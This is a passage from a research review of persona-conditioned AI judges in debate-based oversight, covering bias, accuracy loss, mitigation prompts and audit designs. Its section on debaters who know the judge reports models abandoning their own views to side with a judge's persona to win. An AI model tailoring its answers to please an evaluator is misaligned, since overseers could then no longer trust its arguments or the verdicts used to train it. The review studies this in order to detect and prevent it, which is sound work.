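A later experiment by Carro and colleagues is a harder test of assigned beliefs, because a false belief points directly to the wrong verdict. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten scientific and technological topics. One topic uses the false general belief that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Someone who believes this will tend to think that US policy in the 1970s supported exploratory research into such aircraft, when it restricted an existing market.

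The researchers gave some AI judges the true general belief and others the false one, using several prompting methods. The judges, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, answered before and after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. In most settings debate produced no accuracy gain comparable to the one for human judges, and in some it lowered accuracy.

This result doesn't contradict the COVID-19 study, which compared judges with and without personas but didn't compare judges before and after a debate. The result does show that a good score from a persona judge is not evidence that debate corrects the beliefs assigned in the judge's prompt.

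The researchers also let small panels of AI judges discuss a case. When the judges on a panel were similar, a minority that started with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority that started with the wrong answer corrected it. This happened even when the judges with the right answer were more confident. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed.

### Debaters who know who is judging

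In the COVID-19 debates, letting debaters see the judge's persona changed accuracy by only three verdicts out of 242. But each debater had an assigned side, so it could adapt only its arguments to the persona. A model that can choose its side can also choose the answer the judge would prefer.

Carro and colleagues tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, using 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They asked four models for their view on each question five times, then again in different words, and dropped any question on which a model was inconsistent. Then they told each model it would have to persuade a particular judge and let it choose a side. They wrote each judge's description to conflict with the model's view. For example, if a model had put duty above revenge, the judge was a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice.

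All four models abandoned their own view far more often when they expected such a judge than when they knew nothing about the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did this more often in consultancy, where they had no opponent, and GPT-4o and o3 in debate.

The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, never received the persona, so the experiment shows the effect of announcing a persona, not of judging with one. It still points to a risk in training models on the verdicts of persona-conditioned judges. If a model knows the persona and can choose what to defend, it can earn reward by agreeing with the persona. In a debate, the opponent would still argue the other side, but in a consultancy the judge would hear no argument against its assigned view.

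The same study measured how persuasive the models were, which requires no correct answers. It used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one side wins:

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

In debates where both sides wrote their arguments at the same time, o3 had a rating of 110.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 had 12.9, so o3 should beat Claude about 64% of the time. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their own view. Carro and colleagues say this supports the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

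The judge's own opinions could also explain this result. The "subjective" questions include whether a judge should take a bribe and whether a personal trainer should invent qualifications. The debaters and the model judging them probably agree about those, so a debater arguing for its own view would often also be arguing for the judge's. When another model, GPT-5-chat, compared single arguments without knowing the debaters' views, it usually rated those written against a debater's own view as clearer and more relevant, so the better-written arguments apparently often lost.

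### Personas in moral disputes

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* assigned personas to four models that debated 131 disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. After every turn, each model also rated the case from 1 (blame the post's author) to 5 (blame the others). The researchers chose cases with an average human rating of 3.

Some differences between personas look like differences in values. Authoritarian right-wing personas blamed the author most, and libertarian left-wing personas blamed the author least. When the models explained their priorities, conservative personas gave more weight to loyalty and authority, and liberal personas gave more weight to care and fairness, which is consistent with surveys of real people.

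But part of the shift didn't reflect any particular viewpoint, and its direction depended on the model. GPT-4o averaged 2.86 with no persona and blamed the author more under every group of personas, while Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B blamed the author less with a persona than without one. A change that every persona shares can't represent the views of any one group.

The human average is also a poor target. The researchers picked these disputes because people disagreed about them, so a judge that always answered 3 would match the average perfectly but might represent hardly anyone.

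Asking the model to imagine being a party to the dispute had a larger effect. Across 100 personas, GPT-4o averaged 2.72 as an outside observer, 3.30 when it imagined being the author and 1.82 when it imagined being the author's opponent. A persona that resembles one of the parties could similarly bias a judge toward that party, though the study didn't test that.

The researchers paired personas that had given different ratings and let them debate for up to five turns each. Personas low in openness or agreeableness were more likely to keep their original view.

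When a model with a stubborn persona resists arguments, it is hard to tell why. Real people with little openness may also resist good arguments, in which case the model is portraying them accurately. It might also be ignoring the arguments because it associates the persona with closed-mindedness. The study can't separate these explanations because it compares its results with published psychology research, not with people who took part in the same debates. The models' confidence in their ratings also rose during the debates whether or not their positions changed, so rising confidence doesn't show that a model weighed the arguments.

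### What can be measured without a correct verdict

When a question has no answer key, researchers can measure how often a persona changes the verdict, but they can't tell whether the new verdicts are better or worse.

Researchers can check a judge's reliability without knowing the right verdicts. If both sides of a debate write at the same time, researchers can show the judge the same arguments in both orders. A judge that decides by position in some share of debates, and by content in the rest, will contradict itself in that same share. If this happens in 10% of debates without a persona and 25% with one, the persona has made the judge worse.

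The order of arguments can bias a judge considerably. When the second speaker could see and answer the first speaker's latest argument, the judge used by Carro and colleagues favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing of models. The order in those debates can't simply be reversed, because the replies would no longer make sense. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* did reverse the order of the two answers in its moral disputes. This moved Llama 4 Maverick's average from 2.71, which blames the author, to 3.05, which is roughly neutral. GPT-4o's average changed by only 0.13.

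Consistency across different debates on one question is harder to interpret. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the same answer in 84.5% of the simultaneous debates on a question, even though the debaters changed. If that figure is the average share of verdicts for the answer it chose more often, a judge that flipped a coin in all 24 debates would score about 58%. But a judge that ignored the debaters and always voted for its own opinion would score 100%. Carro and colleagues suspect that prior beliefs played a large part. If a persona raised the score, the judge might only have become more dogmatic.

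Some questions about a moral debate have factual answers, such as whether a debater replied to an objection or whether a party to the dispute broke a promise. Researchers could ask the judge these questions with and without a persona. More wrong answers with the persona would show a loss of competence that a difference in values can't explain. Right answers would be less conclusive, since a judge can understand a debate and still decide it for a bad reason.

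Viewpoint fidelity can also be measured, but this requires people from the group who have read the same debates. The DEBATE benchmark, described on Hugging Face, provides some of the data needed, with public messages and private opinions from more than 2,792 people in the United States who discussed 107 controversial topics. DEBATE found important differences between how real groups behaved and how role-playing models simulated them.

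A persona-conditioned judge that agreed with people could still judge badly, because it could share their weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetoric designed to exploit cognitive biases can shift people's verdicts in a debate. The same rhetoric would shift the verdicts of a judge that imitated people perfectly.

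## Ways to keep a persona from weakening a judge

The easiest remedy is to change a sentence in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues tried twelve such changes on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. For each, they measured the relative drop in accuracy from one persona to another in four subjects. The table gives the average percentage drop, with two figures where they tried two wordings.

| Change to the persona instruction | Able-bodied to physically disabled | Atheist to religious |
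|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 53 |
| "Don't refuse to answer the question" | 48 | 51 |
| Refusing "is not acceptable" | 26 | 46 |
| Try your best while staying within the role | 39, 51 | 83, 71 |
| Avoid stereotypes | 35, 33 | 40, 44 |
| Treat the persona as being as able as any human | 25, 25 | 54, 59 |
| Add "with domain expertise" | 48 | 64 |
| Add "with the required domain-specific skills" | 26 | 74 |
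| Add "who is an expert in the subject" | 50 | 20 |
| Name a profession, such as "a religious physicist" | 6 | 1 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the general instructions have little or no effect. This slightly understates the effect of the warnings against stereotypes, which narrowed both gaps by about ten points, but a gap of a third is still far too large. The results behind these averages are also noisy. In college mathematics, one warning against stereotypes cut the disability gap from 37.5% to 5.9%, and the other reversed the gap.

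The two "try your best" prompts made the religious persona perform much worse. Both told the model to stay within the "scope" or "confines" of the role, which may have led it to look for things a religious person could not do. Someone writing instructions for a judge could easily make the same mistake, for example by asking for the best possible verdict "within this person's perspective".

Telling a judge not to refuse may also just turn its abstentions into hidden errors.

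Naming a profession nearly closed both gaps. Gupta and colleagues object that the subject of a conversation is often unknown in advance. This matters less for a debate judge, because the developer knows the motion beforehand. But a debate about nuclear power can move from physics to construction costs to law, and Gemini 2.5 Flash often refused questions outside its assigned expertise. A religious physicist may also see the issue differently from most religious people, so adding the profession could change the viewpoint the judge is supposed to represent.

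Another option is to change how the prompt introduces the persona. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* compared direct instructions ("You are a Hispanic woman") with surnames ("Ms. Garcia") and with a short interview in which the persona states its gender and race. In all five models, surnames and interviews led to self-descriptions with fewer words that set the persona's group apart from White or male personas. The study did not measure accuracy, so it is unknown whether a less stereotyped persona also reasons better.

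A developer could also ask for a one-word verdict, since personas affected some of the small judges Laddha and colleagues tested much less when the judges did not reason first. But removing the reasoning can lower accuracy more than the persona would. With no persona, Qwen3-4B correctly judged answers on WinoGrande, a test of working out whom a pronoun refers to, 95% of the time with reasoning and 71% without it.

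### Starting from an answer without the persona

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested three prompts meant to keep irrelevant attributes from affecting accuracy. The first states rules, including that such attributes must not change the quality of the answer. The second has the model answer without a persona and then revise that answer in persona. The third combines the two.

Across the nine models overall, the prompts did not improve robustness, and they made expert personas less useful. In the two largest models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, the prompts reduced the harm from irrelevant names and colours without weakening the expert personas. Two models are weak evidence for a size threshold. The irrelevant personas carried no strong stereotype about ability, so the prompts may not work as well for a disabled or religious persona.

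The two prompts that asked for a revision also reduced fidelity, meaning that attributes such as education had less of their expected effect. Luz de Araujo and colleagues think the first answer acted as an anchor. Such an anchor helps a judge on questions of fact but harms it on questions of value. If the default model's verdict puts fairness above loyalty in some dispute, a persona asked to revise that verdict may leave it unchanged. A panel of such judges would then repeat the default judge's verdict.

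Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) showed how strong such an anchor can be in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. They gave personas an argument against their current position and varied only its stated source. When the prompt presented the argument as the persona's own previous turn, 81% to 93% of the personas switched sides, depending on the model. A first verdict that stays in the conversation also appears as the model's own previous turn.

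In an earlier method, described in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword* (Kim, Yang and Jung, 2024), a model solved each problem twice, separately, once with a persona and once without. The same model, given a different prompt, then chose the better solution. It compared the two solutions in both orders and repeated the comparison until its choices agreed. If they still disagreed after five attempts, the method returned "Can't answer".

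In one comparison on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, adding a persona corrected 15.75% of the answers and made 13.78% wrong. The model scored 51% without the persona and 53% with it. A perfect evaluator, choosing the correct answer whenever either version gave one, would have scored 67%. The real evaluator gained much less, raising Llama 3's accuracy on AQuA from 52.2% with the persona alone to 54.1%.

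Across twelve datasets, this method raised GPT-4's score by ten percentage points over the model without a persona, but by only about 1.5 points over the persona alone. A single puzzle task, joining the last letters of several words, accounts for six of the ten points. Still, the gain doesn't seem to come just from running the model more often. On AQuA, GPT-4 scored 76.9% with this method and 73.2% with a majority vote over repeated persona answers, which took more runs.

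A judge could use this method to settle a factual dispute, but a question of values has no correct verdict for the evaluator to find. Because the evaluator has no persona, it would probably choose between the two verdicts by the default model's values, which would defeat the purpose of giving the judge a persona.

### Using the persona only where it helps

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* proposes PRISM, a system that learns when to use a persona. The model writes questions suited to each of 12 expert personas and answers each one with and without the persona. It then compares the two answers in both orders, and the persona counts as helpful only if its answer wins both times. PRISM uses these results to train a gate, a small classifier that either leaves the model unchanged for a new question or switches on an adapter. The adapter is a small set of extra weights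 trained to reproduce the winning persona answers.

On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.4% with no persona, 46.3% with an expert persona matched to the subject, and 68.4% with PRISM. The model's average score for writing and conversation rose from 7.23 to 7.76 out of ten. PRISM protects accuracy mainly by leaving the persona off. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gate switched the adapter on for only about 6% of MMLU questions. In two models trained to reason at length, the gate left the adapter off for at least 97% of all questions.

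This principle suits judges, but PRISM would need two changes. The gate operates once per question, but a debate can mix factual and moral claims in one paragraph. The training labels also come from the model's own preferences, so on moral questions the gate would tend to favour personas that agree with the model.

### A judge in two stages

A developer could instead divide the judge's work, having a model without a persona check the facts and inferences before a model with a persona weighs the values. No published study appears to have tested this on debate judges.

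The first step is to sort the claims into propositions of fact, value and policy, a traditional division from debate studies that *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses. The paper gives each online post a single label, but a debate mixes all three types, so the judge would have to label each claim. Suppose the motion is that a city should ban wood-burning stoves.

1. The first model lists the claims. "Stoves produce a third of the city's soot" is a claim of fact. "Clean air matters more than cheap heating" is a claim of value. The ban itself is a policy, and the case for it depends on both.
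2. For each factual claim, the model records whether the evidence supports it. For each inference, it records whether the conclusion follows, and for each objection, whether the other side replied.
3. The model stops there, without a verdict or a ranking of the arguments, so that it doesn't anchor the second stage.
4. A model with a persona receives the motion, the debate and this record. It must accept the record, explain which values decide the case for this person, and vote.
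5. Someone checks whether its reasons rely on a claim that the record marks as unsupported.

A persona that claimed to know no chemistry would then have less reason to abstain, because the record would already cover the chemistry. If two personas read the same record and disagreed, the disagreement would have to come from the second stage.

Of the tested methods, the answer-then-revise prompts are the closest to this design. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) describes another staged procedure, which first decides whether people broadly agree on a question or legitimately differ. It then judges the values in an answer and separately checks for false facts and invented examples. An answer that fails any check fails overall. The procedure uses no personas and rates single answers rather than debates.

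The main objection to splitting the work is that what counts as a strong reason may depend on values. A debater might defend the stoves because families in the region have heated their homes this way for centuries. The first model might mark this as a fallacious appeal to tradition. A conservative might see the practice's long history as evidence that it serves people well, or think the practice is worth preserving for its own sake. The first model's label would then settle a question of values before the conservative persona saw the case.

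Standards of evidence raise the same problem. Someone who worries most about children's lungs may accept weaker evidence of harm than someone who worries most about heating bills, and neither is necessarily reasoning badly. If the first model applies one standard to everyone, it decides part of the dispute using its own values, which Occhipinti and colleagues found are not neutral.

A partial answer is to restrict the first stage to narrow questions, such as whether a quotation is accurate, whether the sums are right and whether the other side replied. The persona would then decide what is relevant and what standard of evidence to apply. This protects less of the reasoning, because the persona could still misjudge relevance.

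Developers could find out how much the split leaves unprotected by also running the first stage under each persona and comparing the records. The persona makes no difference to items on which the records agree. If they differ on an item, either the persona has impaired the model or the item involves values, and a person would have to decide which. The design would help most in debates with many checkable claims, and the first stage would add little in a dispute about euthanasia where both sides accept the facts.

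The wording that introduces the record may matter too. In all six models Jang and colleagues tested, fewer personas switched sides when an argument came from "another participant" than when it had no stated source. A persona might therefore discount a record that the prompt describes as another model's notes.

### Auditing a judge before using it

To check whether any of these remedies has worked, a developer has to give the judge the same debates with and without its persona.

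1. *Use debates with known answers.* The COVID-19 debates that Rahman and colleagues ran are a good model. Save the transcripts, then give the same ones to the judge with no persona, with the persona "a human", with an irrelevant attribute such as a favourite colour, and with each persona under consideration. Every version needs the same rules about evidence, since a difference in those rules made the COVID-19 result hard to interpret.
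2. *Swap the sides.* Show each debate in both orders and count how often the verdict changes. This works only if the debaters wrote at the same time.
3. *Pair a valid argument with an invalid one for the same conclusion.* Ask only whether the conclusion follows from the premises, which shouldn't depend on anyone's values.
4. *Count abstentions separately.* Keep the raw responses, so that an unreadable verdict doesn't become a vote for one side.
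5. *Tell the debaters about the persona in some debates and hide it in others.* The debaters that Carro and colleagues tested often changed the side they defended when they learned that the judge opposed their view.
6. *Repeat everything for each model and each wording.* Persona effects often don't carry over from one to another.

The second and fourth steps draw on an audit of judges without personas. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that MiniMax-M2.7, one of their stronger judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the order of the two answers. If a persona judge has a similar rate, the persona may not have weakened it, so an audit of that judge should report the rate with and without the persona.

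Yang, Hou and Yang also had pairs of judges debate their verdicts. Accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points when a weak judge was paired with a strong one. But their program recorded any unreadable first verdict as a vote for A and did not log when this happened. They therefore do not attribute the gain to the debate, and they recommend saving every response and intermediate vote.

The third step can separate poor reasoning from a difference in values. Suppose the judge accepts arguments at these invented rates:

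| Judge | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 90% | 20% | 70 points |
| Persona, conclusion it favours | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| Persona, conclusion it opposes | 70% | 15% | 55 points |

The difference measures how well the judge tells valid arguments from invalid ones. It averages 45 points with the persona, 25 fewer than without it. With the persona, the judge also accepts far more arguments, both valid and invalid, when the conclusion fits the persona's views, which is belief bias. If the persona changed only the judge's values, the difference would be about 70 points in every row.

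An audit of this kind is large but feasible. Detecting a loss of three percentage points took about 870 questions in the earlier example. With 12 personas, three wordings and both orders, that makes

12 × 3 × 2 × 870 = 62,640 verdicts per model.

Laddha and colleagues collected 64,824 judgments per configuration, although their texts were shorter than most debates. Some of the 36 combinations of persona and wording would look harmful by chance when compared with the baseline. The Holm correction, which Yang, Hou and Yang used, deals with this by ranking the p-values. The smallest must be below 0.05/36 (about 0.0014), the next below 0.05/35, and so on until one fails.

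If the persona makes no difference, the model may have ignored it. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), where AI agents with personas drafted constitutions, two of six model families failed to sustain an adversarial persona, and did so from the start rather than under pressure from the other agents. The audit should therefore include some questions where the persona ought to change the answer.

Repeating the audit with several wordings also guards against drawing a conclusion that depends on one wording. Weeber and colleagues compared six ways of conveying the same user identity to seven models. The responses were highly correlated overall, but the way the identity was conveyed could still change the conclusion about whether a model treated groups differently. The same caution applies to personas that a model is asked to adopt.

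A judge that does well on questions with known answers may still judge open questions poorly. Phi-4 ranked first among Laddha and colleagues' 16 judges at deciding whether an answer was correct, but only ninth at rating the quality of conversations. The audit can therefore rule out a judge that has become incompetent, but passing it doesn't show that a judge will weigh moral arguments well.

For a panel, the audit should also report how strongly the judges' errors are correlated. Yang, Hou and Yang sampled verdicts repeatedly from single models. On one benchmark, the error correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models (0 would mean independent errors). Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

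Their formula for correlated votes implies that an error correlation of 0.7 would cut the accuracy of the earlier three-judge panel from 78.4% to 70.4%, barely above a single judge's 70%. Panels of different models were also less accurate than they would have been if their errors were independent. None of these judges had a persona, so a developer would need to use the verdicts from the first step to measure whether personas make the errors less correlated.

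### Whether the judge represents the group

A judge can pass all these tests and still misrepresent the people it is supposed to stand for. To check this, a developer can ask real members of the group for their verdicts before and after each debate, then compare these with the verdicts of the matching persona, the default judge, and a persona from a different group. If the matching persona's verdicts are no closer to the real ones than the other two judges' are, the persona isn't helping the judge represent the group.

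Jang and colleagues tested the first requirement, that personas start out with the right opinions, by giving 640 detailed Korean personas eight policy questions from national surveys. They compared the personas' answers with the survey results group by group. If more women than men favoured a policy in the survey, for example, the same should be true of the personas. With OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, the direction matched in only 49 of 110 comparisons, was reversed in 51 and was tied in ten. None of the six models matched in more than 51 comparisons.

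Many of the real differences were small, so the survey may have the direction wrong in some cases. But the personas did no better on the 39 comparisons where the real difference exceeded five percentage points, with 14 matches and 19 reversals. The format probably contributed to the mismatches, since each persona had to choose one of two positions at temperature 0, and on seven of the eight questions more than 65% of the personas chose the same one. At temperature 1, there were 44 matches.

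Personas brought the overall averages closer to the survey. The model's mean error was 41 points with no persona and 30 with age, sex, education and region. Adding a full life story made no measurable difference, with an error of 31 points. The personas were also much too alike. On the original questionnaire, two personas of the same age, sex, education and region chose the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people. A panel of such judges would make each group look far more united than it is.

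The results were better when the researchers built personas that included occupation and party, using the records of 498 people surveyed for a 2017 public deliberation about two nuclear reactors. When real groups differed in support by more than five points, the models usually identified the more supportive group. They still misjudged the level of support by 10 to 32 points on average, depending on the model. Political affiliation may therefore be worth including in a judge's profile when the motion is political, even though it was among the attributes that lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy.

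A model may also identify a group's majority opinion without reproducing how opinions vary within the group. On American survey questions, *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* found that Llama-3.3-70B often identified the majority view, but its answers were further from the real distribution than random answers would have been. It gave a single option a probability above 99.9% in 88% of cases. The much smaller OLMo-2-7B came closest to the real distributions, and the interview format brought it slightly closer.

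The persona that best matches a group's labels sometimes describes someone outside that group. In one comparison by Yang and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B best matched the labels of older African American annotators when it was given the persona of a 25-year-old Hispanic woman. It matched 76.7% of the labels with that persona and 75.2% with no persona. The difference is small enough that it could easily be chance, and it is not evidence that the model was simulating the annotators.

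A judge also needs to stay faithful to its persona when it encounters counterarguments. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) gave personas of politicians altered debates and counted how often their votes changed. With two Llama 3 models, personas from parties at the political extremes changed their votes more often than those from the centre-left. The study suggests that a model has difficulty maintaining a persona that conflicts with its own leanings, so counterarguments easily change the persona's vote. If so, a persona-conditioned judge would be least reliable for the viewpoints furthest from the model's own.

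A persona can also make a model argue more like a human without improving its reasoning. *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs* (2026) compared how models and human political debaters respond to attacks on their character. Personas made the models' responses more like the debaters' but, in the study's assessment, did not give the models genuine argumentative reasoning.

A change of position after a debate also doesn't prove that the other participants' arguments caused it. Between 35% and 50% of Jang and colleagues' personas changed position over three rounds of discussion. When the researchers let each persona see only its own earlier turns, the groups in five of six models ended up with nearly the same split of opinion as in the full discussion. An audit of a debate judge needs a similar control, in which the judge receives the motion but no arguments. If its verdicts hardly differ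 from those it gives after the full debate, the debaters have had little influence on them.
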